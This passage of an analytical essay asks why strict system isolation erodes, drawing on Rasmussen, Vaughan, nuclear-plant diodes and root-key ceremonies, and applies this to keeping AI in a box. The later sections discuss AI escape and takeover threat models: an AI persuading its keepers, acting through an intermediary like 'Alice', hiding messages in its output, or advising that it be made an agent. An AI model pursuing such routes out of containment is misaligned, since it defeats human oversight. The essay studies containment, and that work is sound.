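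| The team bears 10% of the loss | +$4,000 | −$5,000 |
| The team bears 60% of the loss | −$1,000 | −$5,000 |
| The team pays the organisation $9,800 a year for the exception | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| A safe approved service already saves the team $4,900 of the $5,000 | −$100 | −$9,900 |

Warning the team about the danger does little, because the team would still gain by opening the connection even if the risk were ten times what it thought. Making the team responsible for the loss works only if its share exceeds half, and few teams could pay half of $10 million. The fee of $9,800 equals the part of the expected loss that falls on everyone else, so charging it makes the team's net gain or loss the same as the organisation's. If auditors catch one in ten unapproved openings, the fine for each one caught must exceed $48,000 to outweigh a gain of $4,800.

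The approved service instead leaves the team with almost nothing more to gain from the exception, but only if it is nearly as good as the open connection. If the service saved the team only $4,000, the exception would still be worth another $1,000 to the team and would cost the team only $200 in risk. The organisation also has to pay for the service, and the table leaves out that cost.

Sometimes the team is right to want the connection. If monitoring cut the added risk to 0.04 percentage points, the expected loss would be $4,000 and the organisation would gain $1,000 a year, less the cost of the monitoring. A rule against every opening would then be wasteful. In practice, the team can usually estimate its savings quite accurately, but nobody knows the added risk to a hundredth of a percentage point.

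People notice who will bear a loss. One employee Adams and Sasse interviewed cheerfully admitted to carrying out certain transactions under other people's passwords so that those people would be blamed if anything went wrong.

### Drift and the normalization of deviance

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, studied how many such choices by individuals and teams combine. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's work as moving within a space with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first edge, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do things, and both pressures move the work towards the safety edge. People vary their methods all the time, so sooner or later somebody is likely to cross it.

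Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Several groups had made decisions that left less room for error. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ferry carried too many passengers, and managers put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to do its own job cheaply, and none could see how the decisions combined.

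Extra layers of defence do not prevent this, because nothing visible happens when one of them fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network has three independent defences, each of which stops nine attacks in ten, and that ten serious attacks arrive every year. One attack in a thousand gets through, so the operator can expect one breach a century. If staff disable one defence to save time, the expected rate rises to one a decade. The chance of five years without a breach is

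0.999^50 ≈ 95 per cent with all three defences

0.99^50 ≈ 60 per cent with two

Five quiet years are therefore likely either way, and they tell the staff very little about whether the missing defence mattered.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what organisations conclude from such quiet periods by examining the loss of two American space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes her term "the normalization of deviance" as the process by which departures from a norm, such as a safety protocol, become ingrained in an organisation. On flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. Each time, engineers looked for the cause and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. The shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the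 damage as an acceptable risk. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted, so the standard loosened gradually.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why people at NASA did not recognize the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances had been so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. When damage became frequent, it looked like part of normal operation. NASA's managers also had a schedule to keep, and Congress decided their funding every year. They stopped flights for plainly dangerous faults but did not delay launches to study ambiguous ones.

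The engineers and managers at NASA mostly followed the rules, and Vaughan found that this reassured them that they had done everything possible for safety. Before each launch, they presented their evidence at a formal review meant to challenge it. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for information, so they tended to confirm what the groups had decided. Over many flights, the reviews made acceptance of the damage official.

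Rasmussen and Vaughan would explain differently why a network connection that a company gave a contractor for one month is still open a year later. Rasmussen would say it stays open because closing it would slow down repairs and make work for somebody, and that it will stay open as long as those pressures last. He would expect more such connections when budgets are tight, and fewer if a cheaper alternative became available. Vaughan would say that somebody reviewed the connection after the first month, saw that nothing had gone wrong and renewed it. She would expect each renewal to be easier than the last, and the next contractor to get a connection because this one did, possibly even after the original saving had disappeared. The compliance budget also implies that the administrator is less likely to close the connection in a month full of other compulsory tasks.

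An organisation's records could help decide between these explanations. If requests for exceptions follow deadlines and staff cuts, that supports Rasmussen's explanation. If reviewers justify new exceptions by pointing to old ones that caused no trouble, that supports Vaughan's. Both processes may well occur in the same company.

Rasmussen and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, which is a weakness. Rasmussen relied on investigations of accidents such as Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and Vaughan on two shuttle losses at one agency. Such evidence leaves out organisations that drifted for decades without an accident, or that noticed the drift and stopped it. It shows that drift can end in disaster, but not how often it does.

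Even a serious accident may not cure the problem for good. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps pushing them, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with its own funding and authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Foam had been breaking off shuttle fuel tanks for years when, 17 years after Challenger, a piece damaged Columbia's wing and caused the loss of the shuttle.

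### AI services at work

Office workers now face a similar choice with AI services. An employer may forbid staff from pasting company documents into a public chatbot, or block the chatbot's website on the office network. An employee who uses it anyway, perhaps on a personal phone, saves time right away, but a leak of the documents would mostly hurt the company and its customers.

A block on the office network would probably stop some of this use. It would also move some to personal devices, where the employer has no record of what staff have uploaded.

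Staff would have less reason to get round the block if the employer also offered an approved chatbot that did the work nearly as well. If the approved chatbot were much worse, staff would still think the forbidden one was worth the risk, as with the approved service in the table.

### Are users the weak link?

Security specialists often say that users are the weak link, and some people in these studies seem to support this. One employee Adams and Sasse interviewed thought a wife's maiden name made a good password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. Attackers look for such mistakes. If users are the weak link, the answer is more training, closer supervision and penalties.

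Adams and Sasse replied that the restriction was usually at fault. Nobody had told that employee how attackers guess passwords, because the security department believed that the less users knew, the safer the system would be. Staff at the construction firm, where security was poor and they could see the threats for themselves, took exemplary care of their own passwords, which is hard to explain if users are careless by nature. Sasse and Rashid add that employees who choose productivity over security are usually making the same choice as their organisation.

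This reply is convincing for passwords, because a company can often make them easier and safer at once. The technology company that Adams and Sasse studied decided to let staff who had many passwords log in once for all their systems. Isolation is harder to improve in this way. A better-designed transfer station can make it quicker to bring a file across an air gap, but it will still be slower than a cable, and some of what people want from a connection, such as live data, cannot be carried across by hand. Better design also does not solve the problem of shared losses, because a team with a convenient approved route may still prefer a slightly faster one if other people bear the risk.

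Sasse and Rashid suggest a compromise they call "break the glass", after the fire alarm. The system lets people in without permission when they need access, but flags that they have done so. In a hospital, a doctor could open an urgent record without borrowing a colleague's password, and the security staff would know who had opened it and learn where the normal permissions were too narrow. This works only if somebody reads the flags. Sasse and Rashid warn that people start to ignore alarms when as few as one in ten is false, and in a busy hospital nearly all the flags would come from doctors doing their jobs.

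## Where strict isolation has lasted

SIPRNet, Natanz and Davis-Besse became well known because something got in. A network that stays closed for another year makes no news, and its operators may prefer not to describe it at all. The famous cases therefore cannot give a failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five eroded systems becomes publicly known, but only one in 200 intact ones. If e is the true share of isolated systems that have eroded, their share among the publicly known cases is

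0.2e / (0.2e + 0.005(1 − e))

This comes to 99 per cent if 80 per cent of all systems have eroded, and 82 per cent if only 10 per cent have, so erosion would look like the normal outcome in either case.

Choosing cases because they lasted has the opposite bias, so these cases cannot show how often isolation erodes either. But one good case is enough to refute the claim that isolation always erodes, and several may suggest what keeps a system closed.

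### One-way links at nuclear plants

A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre joins a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has nothing that can emit light, so no software change can make it send anything back. On an ordinary network connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived. With a diode, software on the sending side has to supply those confirmations, and it often sends data more than once because the receiver cannot request missing pieces.

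At a nuclear plant, a data diode lets office staff see live readings from the equipment, which is much of what managers want from a connection, and blocks commands and malware coming the other way. A diode between the office and plant networks at Davis-Besse would have stopped the Slammer worm from reaching the plant network.

The binding US rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations), dates from 2009 and does not mention diodes. It requires "high assurance" that a plant's important computers are adequately protected, with several layers of defence. The one-way design comes from guidance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), puts the most critical equipment at Level 4 and allows data to flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from there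 to Level 2. Any exception for communication that starts at a lower level needs a full justification and a risk analysis. Most operators instead follow an industry template, which also separates the highest levels with one-way devices, according to *What Is NEI 08-09*, a summary by the security company Tripwire.

NRC inspectors check the results at every plant, whether or not anything has gone wrong, which avoids much of the selection problem. They have completed two full rounds at the country's 55 operating plants since 2022, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). They recorded 339 deficiencies, or roughly three per inspection, under 73 security controls. The template's controls cover management and operations as well as technology, so it is unclear from the total how many deficiencies,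 if any, involved a diode. Some operators blamed unclear guidance for many of the deficiencies.

Inspectors also told the auditors that most plants' security programmes had not changed significantly since 2021, which is fairly good evidence that the one-way links are still in place. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry and has an interest in reassuring the public, states in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that every plant uses either air gaps or hardware isolation devices. No operator has ever reported an event under the NRC's special rule for cyberattacks, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the rules, explains that operators used the general safety and security reporting rules instead.

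Somebody has to replace a data diode or run a cable around it to let traffic flow both ways. The operator must evaluate the change beforehand, and inspectors can ask to see the analysis. Adding a firewall rule takes a few minutes, and a colleague might never notice.

The diode also blocks software updates, which the plant still needs. The draft guide lets staff carry them in by hand if several different safeguards ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. NEI lists similar precautions, such as virus scans and authorising a device only for a specific task, and concludes that plants are well protected from attacks like Stuxnet. That seems too confident. Stuxnet also travelled on portable media, and when it was new, a scan for known malware would have missed it. Its makers had signed parts of it with keys stolen from two hardware companies, so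 Windows accepted those parts as genuine. In August 2018, when inspectors had finished 13 of a later series of inspections, NRC slides still listed portable media among the areas that needed more guidance.

### Root keys in a safe

A certificate authority vouches for a website by signing its certificate with a secret number called a private key. Browsers accept the signature because they trust the authority's root key. Anyone who copied that key could impersonate almost any website, so the authority keeps it on equipment with no network connection.

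This isolation hardly disrupts the authority's work because the authority rarely needs the root key. It uses the key to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, which stay online and sign the certificates for websites, millions of them a day at the largest authorities. The authority may use the root key only about once a year, to approve a new intermediate key or to update the list of intermediate keys that browsers should no longer trust.

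When a certificate authority needs to use its root key, staff hold a signing ceremony. Several people are present, and none can unlock the equipment alone. Following a written script, they take the equipment out of its safe, load the request from removable media, check it, sign it and carry the result away. Then they seal everything again, usually on camera. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules, requires authorities to keep root systems offline and to have a person give a direct command for each root signature. An outside auditor must witness the creation of a new root key or examine a recording of it. Browser makers can enforce these rules by ceasing to trust an authority, which would destroy its business. Connecting the root key to a network would save at most a few days of work a year.

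The internet's domain-name system has a similar root key, which its keepers use in public ceremonies about four times a year. In February 2020 a safe would not open, so they postponed the ceremony for several days and had a locksmith drill the safe. The delay disrupted nothing, because each ceremony produces signatures well before anyone needs them. A plant manager whose production line has stopped cannot wait several days for a remote expert.

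The best-known failure is DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The signing servers stood in a well-protected room, but the intruder could reach them from the company's office network. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month of the news. Other authorities could see that a similar opening might put them out of business.

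### Hardware that uses a key without releasing it

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them on request. A program sends it a document to sign, and the module returns the signature. The key never leaves the module in readable form. Banks use these modules to check card PINs, and certificate authorities keep root and intermediate keys in them. A key in a connected module can serve a busy network all day, unlike a root key kept offline.

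Laboratories test hardware security modules against government standards, and the CA/Browser Forum requires certificate authorities to use certified ones. Since June 2023 it has also required software publishers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, to make it harder to steal keys like those used to sign Stuxnet. Many modules have no command that exports a protected key, so an owner who wanted a key outside the module would have to create a new one and get everyone to trust it. Owners have little reason to do this, because the module already does everything they need the key for, which makes an isolated key almost as useful as an exposed one.

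In 2019, researchers at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, showed that they could take over one manufacturer's module remotely and read out its secrets. A more basic limitation is that a module protects the key but cannot detect whether a request to use it is legitimate. DigiNotar also kept its keys in modules, but staff had apparently left some of the keys active so that the servers could carry out routine tasks automatically. The intruder could therefore use those keys without copying them.

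### Guards between classified networks

Military and intelligence agencies also move files between networks with different classification levels through guarded transfer points called cross-domain solutions. A typical transfer point accepts only certain file types. It takes each file apart, checks the contents against a set of rules and builds a clean copy for the other side, sometimes after a person has reviewed the file. Approved files and messages get through, but a user on one network cannot open a direct connection to the other.

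The US government runs a testing programme for these systems, and the National Security Agency sets design requirements for them under the name "Raise the Bar", according to a presentation published by INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers. Changing what a guard lets through can therefore require new tests and a new authorisation, which take far longer than plugging in a drive.

The evidence that guards have lasted is weaker than the evidence for diodes or root keys, because the agencies that run guards rarely publish their failures. Guards work best on messages with a fixed form, such as a ship's position, because a program can check every field. It is much easier to hide something in a long report or a photograph. Guards also protect little if people can go around them. For example, guards at SIPRNet's official crossings could not inspect the drives and discs in users' pockets.

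### Where the conditions fail

In all four arrangements, users need little two-way traffic or can wait for it, and they get most of the value through a narrow channel. The people who enforce the rule are outside the team that would gain from an opening, and making an opening is usually slow and visible. Four hand-picked arrangements cannot show which of these features matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together, but cases where one is missing give some idea.

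One-way diodes suit today's nuclear plants because the people who control the reactor work on site, but the need for two-way traffic can grow. A remote operator has to send commands in, and autonomous systems could reduce staffing costs. In the slides *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, NRC staff warn that remote access and autonomous operation "could jeopardize the current perimeter-based cybersecurity architecture". The staff are studying zero trust, an alternative that protects individual users and machines and relies less on a perimeter around them.

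Strict isolation is harder to maintain when people need frequent access to the isolated material. US rules allow companies to store safeguards information, which includes sensitive details of how nuclear plants protect themselves, only on standalone computers. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to let people view it over a network, through a system that keeps the documents off their own machines. It described the present arrangement as a "significant burden", particularly for companies that design security into new reactors. Designers probably need to consult and revise such documents all the time, so having to use a separate computer disrupts their work far more than a yearly ceremony disrupts a certificate authority's. If the NRC adopts the proposal, the change will be an open policy decision rather than erosion in the strict sense, but it will still have been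 made because isolation got in the way of useful work.

Isolation rules enforced by an outside regulator have held up against some pressure. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a rule that covered fewer systems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused (NRC, 2021). No plant manager could have narrowed the rule alone, whereas the Pentagon could lift its own ban on flash drives.

But enforcers can also become less strict. In May 2025 a presidential order told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor operators. The NRC is moving from cybersecurity inspections every two years to every three, which cuts the yearly number from 27 to 19, and each inspection team loses one of its two contractors. The 2026 proposal would also drop about 19 per cent of the controls in the NRC's guide. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability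 to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal's aim is simply to save reactor owners money, though the group's main concern is terrorist attack. These changes don't remove any diodes, but they give an operator more time to bypass one before an inspector visits.

The NRC reported 64 findings from security inspections of all kinds in 2025, down 48 per cent, while the number of inspections fell by only 10 per cent. Plants may have improved, or inspectors may have found less because they have done only the minimum required on cybersecurity since July 2025.

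Even well-isolated systems can be opened up quickly and without outsiders noticing. Nobody can secretly copy a key out of a sound hardware security module, but an administrator can let one more program request signatures, and nobody outside the company would see the change. After enough such permissions, much of the company can use the key even though it has never left the module.

### Would a general-purpose AI meet the conditions?

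No long record exists of anyone keeping a general-purpose AI in strict isolation, but judging from these older systems, such an AI would probably meet few of the conditions. People want it to read their files, look things up, run programs and act on the results, which requires constant traffic in both directions. Users cannot list in advance what the next task will need, so it is hard to design a narrow channel that preserves most of the AI's usefulness. Opening a connection can take only a one-line change to a configuration file. Outside enforcement would be the easiest condition to add, since a regulator could require isolation whatever the AI was for. But the regulator would face the same pressure as the NRC, and probably more of it, because users would lose much more from the isolation.

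Customers can use an AI model without receiving its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Similarly, a program can use a key held in a hardware security module without receiving the key. Isolating the weights helps prevent theft of the model, but it doesn't limit what the model can affect through its answers and tools.

A narrower use of AI could meet most of the conditions. Nuclear companies are increasingly interested in AI that improves how plants run, according to the NRC slides. A model on the office side of a diode could monitor a pump's readings and flag a bearing that was wearing out, without any change to the diode. If the company later wanted the model to slow the pump by itself, someone would have to build a connection back into the plant.

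## The argument that an AI box will be opened because it is less useful

Writers on AI risk were arguing about AI boxes some twenty years before anyone had an AI that seemed to need one. At first they mostly asked whether a clever enough AI could persuade its keepers to let it out. The idea that keepers might open the box for their own benefit came later, and it combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The conceptual claim is that any useful output already lets the AI influence the world, so a useful box is never fully closed. The behavioural claim is that keepers will widen the AI's channel to the outside world because a wider one is more useful to them. Only the behavioural claim resembles what happened to SIPRNet.

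### From persuasion to usefulness

In 2002 Yudkowsky published a short dialogue in which one speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other speaker replies that an AI much cleverer than a human would make the programmers want to let it out. By then Yudkowsky had played the first two of his role-play games, with $10 at stake in one and $20 in the other. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

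The rules Yudkowsky suggested for later games leave out most of the concerns of a keeper with work to do. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper really decides to set the AI free. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a microscopic manufacturing machine, or gives the AI a web connection that can only request pages, that doesn't count as a win, though Yudkowsky grants that a real AI could obviously use either to escape. A real keeper might have practical reasons to allow such things. The AI's usefulness hardly matters in the game either. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the other player can simply type that the AI has supplied one, and the gatekeeper has to accept it. Yudkowsky left these things out because he was testing whether text alone could take over a person's mind.

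The philosopher David Chalmers brought usefulness into the discussion. In a talk described in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he suggested developing advanced AI inside simulated worlds that nothing could leak out of. (The singularity is a supposed point at which AIs start designing ever better AIs.) When he wrote the talk up in 2010, he conceded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI has to affect people to be useful to them, and even watching it lets information out. He added that its creators would presumably have some way to give it more access, for example to the internet, and that many of the benefits might come from doing so. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, because he thought them almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

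Others tried to design a channel narrow enough to be safe. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They found that no method of control was sufficient, but they wanted physical confinement in every case and thought an oracle was safer than an AI that was free to act. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligent AI while people benefited from it. In its strictest form, people would ask only questions that had two equally likely answers and that they could answer by themselves. Each reply then carries one bit, so a hundred replies carry about as much as a dozen letters of text, which leaves little room for a hidden message. But people have little reason to build an AI that tells them so little and only answers questions they could answer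 without it.

By 2016, the burden of boxing an AI had become a topic in its own right. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) covers how to test an AGI, an AI as generally capable as a person, before anyone relies on it. It grades containment as light, medium or heavy according to how burdensome it is, and warns that heavy containment would be too burdensome for a project with competitors. Restricting the AI to narrow output makes it less useful, and developers who work behind an air gap may set up connections that bypass it.

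The same month, Sotala (2016) stated the behavioural claim most directly in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. Confinement depends on an AI's builders wanting to keep it confined, and Sotala listed reasons why they might not, starting with profit and competition. He expected this pressure to appear while AIs were still narrow and to grow as they became more general.

Yudkowsky's side of the debate now argues both that developers won't keep an AI in a box and that the box wouldn't work if they did. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes both claims. It says that sceptics insisted fifteen years earlier that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom, but that companies now make every effort to connect their models to the internet.

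The contrast is fair, but it is not quite a successful forecast. By the website's own account, the reply to those sceptics was that anyone could make an AI safe by burying the computers in concrete, but the AI would then be useless. That reply identifies a drawback of boxing an AI but does not predict what its keepers will do. Sotala and *The AGI Containment Problem* did predict this, several years before companies connected chatbots to email and the web, so they deserve more of the credit if the prediction has come true.

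### Alice

*If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, whose employers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. If the technology is beyond what humans could invent, Alice will have to do many things that she does not fully understand, such as ordering parts and assembling them as the AI directs, so the AI will be able to act in the physical world through her.

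Alice, like the package server with access to the whole internet, is a single allowlist entry that gives the AI a path to much more. She breaks no rule, and the AI would still act through her even if her employers enforced their isolation policy perfectly for fifty years. The history of flash drives and forgotten firewall rules is therefore not evidence for the conceptual claim. Refuting that claim would not keep the box closed either, because its keepers might widen a perfectly safe channel just to get more work done.

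An AI with no influence is useless, but the example does not show that any influence is unsafe. An AI that tells Alice yes or no has much less influence than one that sends her a blueprint, and a blueprint that three engineers can follow line by line is less dangerous than one that nobody understands. The risk depends largely on whether Alice can check what she receives. Some problems, like a sudoku, are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

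The website's reply is that people want a superintelligent AI to do things humans can't, so checking one of its inventions would be like trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race that had a strong incentive to trick its customers. This is persuasive for a new organism or a complicated machine, which could do harm in ways nobody tests for, but much less so for a solution that people can check completely without understanding how it was found.

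People may stop checking an AI's advice even where they could check it. Sotala describes an AI that stays in its box but ends up in control, because its advice has been good for years and nobody can be blamed for following it. The keepers' behaviour makes the conceptual problem worse, even though nobody has loosened the box's restrictions.

### Tools and agents

Perhaps nobody needs a box at all. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, criticised the research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded for neglecting this possibility. Holden Karnofsky then helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities. His model for a safe AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He described such a "tool" and an "agent" as programs that share their first step:

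Both: calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data D

Tool: then show A to the user, with its likely results

Agent: then carry out A

Karnofsky thought that a tool in this sense, unlike an agent in a box, would have no motives of its own and so no reason to trick anybody or to get out.

But if the difference is one step, somebody can easily put the step back. Readers made this point in the comments under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the article, and one predicted that tools "won't remain mere tools for long" because agents are faster and more capable. Karnofsky had already heard the argument that people would build agents to outrace other teams. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and would presumably ignore a theory of safe agents too. He did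 not rule out that people would do this, but thought the world would then need security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

Karnofsky also suggested that programmers could gradually give a tool more autonomy in collecting data, letting it skip human review of a step once it was clear that the step worked as intended. This is reasonable if the trials are demanding, but NASA came to accept damaged O-rings in much the same way.

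Yudkowsky replied that most software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically, because getting a person's advice would be more trouble than it was worth.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed this into the fullest case against relying on tools. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how far a process can speed up when one part of it stays slow. If a human takes a share h of the time and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

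speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The overall speedup stays below 1/h, however large s becomes. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision therefore cannot more than double its speed. That limit would be ruinous against rivals with no overseer.

The formula also shows why the pressure grows as AI improves. Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. Review is 10 per cent of the total, and few managers would object to it. If a better AI does its part in one hour, review takes half the total time, even though the reviewer is no slower or less useful than before. If the AI needs six minutes, review takes about 91 per cent, and skipping it makes the whole job eleven times as fast.

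Reviewers may also become less useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents give better answers than tools, even to people who only want answers. An agent can choose which data to look at, run an experiment, consult a database or spend longer on a hard part. It can also just answer, so once it has enough experience to know when to do that, it should do at least as well as a tool. If this is right, isolating an AI makes its results worse, as well as slower to get because someone has to carry them out of the box by hand.

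*Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, adds that a tool AI might advise its owner to make it an agent. Its task is to find the best plan its owner could carry out, and because the AI is one of the owner's most effective resources, that plan may be to let the AI do the job. The post calls this a "somewhat weaker argument", but a keeper would find the advice hard to dismiss because it need not involve any deception.

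Events have mostly borne out Gwern's argument. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But as the trading example shows, Gwern's argument from speed bears mainly on the pressure to drop approval prompts, not the pressure to widen a program's reach. A trading program acts without asking anyone, yet it needs to do little besides place orders, and the firm can cap their size. Speed gave the firm a reason to remove human approval, but no reason to let the program read the staff's email. The argument about better answers does bear on reach, because an agent needs access to whatever it looks up.

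Gwern also acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". Whether that pressure leads to adoption depends on what opposes it.

### The prediction in five premises

Put together from these texts, the behavioural claim has five premises:

1. Isolation withholds value.
2. The people who decide whether to open the box gain from that value.
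3. Rivals who open their boxes gain an advantage.
4. Openings are easier to make than to reverse.
5. The harm is not visible beforehand.

If keepers would gain from making an opening in the box, they have a motive to make one, and competition puts those who resist at a disadvantage. If openings are also hard to reverse, they accumulate, and if the harm is invisible, keepers get no obvious signal to stop. The argument is weaker when one of these premises is false, but it doesn't fail entirely, since a keeper with no rivals, for example, may still open the box with less urgency.

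### What a narrow channel can carry

Mathematics is the best counterexample to the premise that isolating an AI makes it less useful. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026), he used an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

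An isolated AI could do such work. Mathematicians write the theorem statement in Lean and carry it in with a library of known results. The AI searches for a proof for as long as necessary and writes it to a file. Somebody carries the file to another computer, where a checking program accepts or rejects it. The AI needs no live data because mathematical definitions won't change during the search. The people outside don't need to trust the AI or understand its methods, but they must make sure that the statement means what they intended and that the checker has no flaw the AI could exploit through the file.

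The output can even be large. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anybody could read for hidden messages. The channel is still narrow because the checker's verdict is a single yes or no. If mathematicians then study the proof for its ideas, more of the AI's influence gets through, but still much less than if Alice built a machine.

An AI in a box can still be useful, since one of the most valuable things that AI has produced could have come out of one. In practice, the AI's channel to the outside was wider than it had to be. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, and such a conversation is slower and more awkward through a courier.

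The premise does much better with other kinds of work, as a few examples show.

| Task | What the AI needs | What it sends out | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | The statement and known results | A proof file | A program checks every step |
| Suggest a new drug | A copy of published data | A list of compounds | Trials take years and may miss rare harms |
| Handle a customer's email | New messages all day | Replies and bookings | The customer may notice a mistake later |
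| Repair a failing server | Live readings | Commands within minutes | The results appear after the commands have run |

A box would hardly affect an AI's work on a proof, and would add little to the years that a drug already spends in trials. It would make the AI nearly useless for answering email or managing a server, because those tasks depend on reacting to what has just happened. Much commercial demand is for such work. If Anyone Builds It points out that AIs bring in more profit when they can read a customer's email and use the web. A company that wanted only theorems would lose little income by keeping its box shut, but few companies want only theorems, and a company whose model could do both kinds of work would lose a great deal.

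### Who gains from opening the box

The objection to the premise about gain is that keepers also risk losses. A company may face lawsuits or bankruptcy if its AI gets out of control, so it ought to be careful for its own sake. Sotala accepts that this could restrain large, established companies, but expects start-ups to take the risk to overtake them. He also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Trading firms knew such losses were possible but let software make decisions anyway because the profits were large.

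If an AI could cause a catastrophe, its keeper would bear an even smaller share of the loss. A chief executive would suffer along with everyone else, but a company can lose no more than everything it owns, and that would not cover damage on such a scale.

People may also open the box for reasons other than money. Sotala mentions people who think it wrong to confine an AI, and people near death or losing a war who would gamble on its help. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) adds criminal and terrorist motives, and suggests that some creators might even put their AI in charge of a major corporation. Keepers may also open the box because they have come to believe that the AI is safe. If they are right, the box has served its purpose. An opened box is therefore not always evidence that the keepers put usefulness ahead of caution, because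 that depends on what they knew when they opened it.

### Rivals and models for internal use only

Sotala points out that one team's successful box may be of limited benefit if another team later sets its own AI free. The number of teams matters a good deal. If each of ten developers had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its box shut for a year, and they all decided independently, the chance that all ten boxes stayed shut would be

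0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent for one year

0.95^50 ≈ 8 per cent for five years

Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. That could make things worse, because one developer opening its box may lead others to do the same. It could also make things better, because a law that bound them all would remove the advantage of going first. The best objection to the premise about rivals is that this kind of competition results from rules that governments can change. The usual reply is that a government's rules don't apply outside its borders. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* argues that if one company held back, an AI from somebody more reckless would control the future.

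A partial test of this argument came in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) describes a middle option in which outsiders would get limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. At least for mathematics, this would come close to selling the uses whose results people can check.

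The debate is only weak evidence against the premise. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly, yet people inside both wanted to forgo selling models far more capable than the ones already on sale. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. But neither statement is a commitment, and some of the employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

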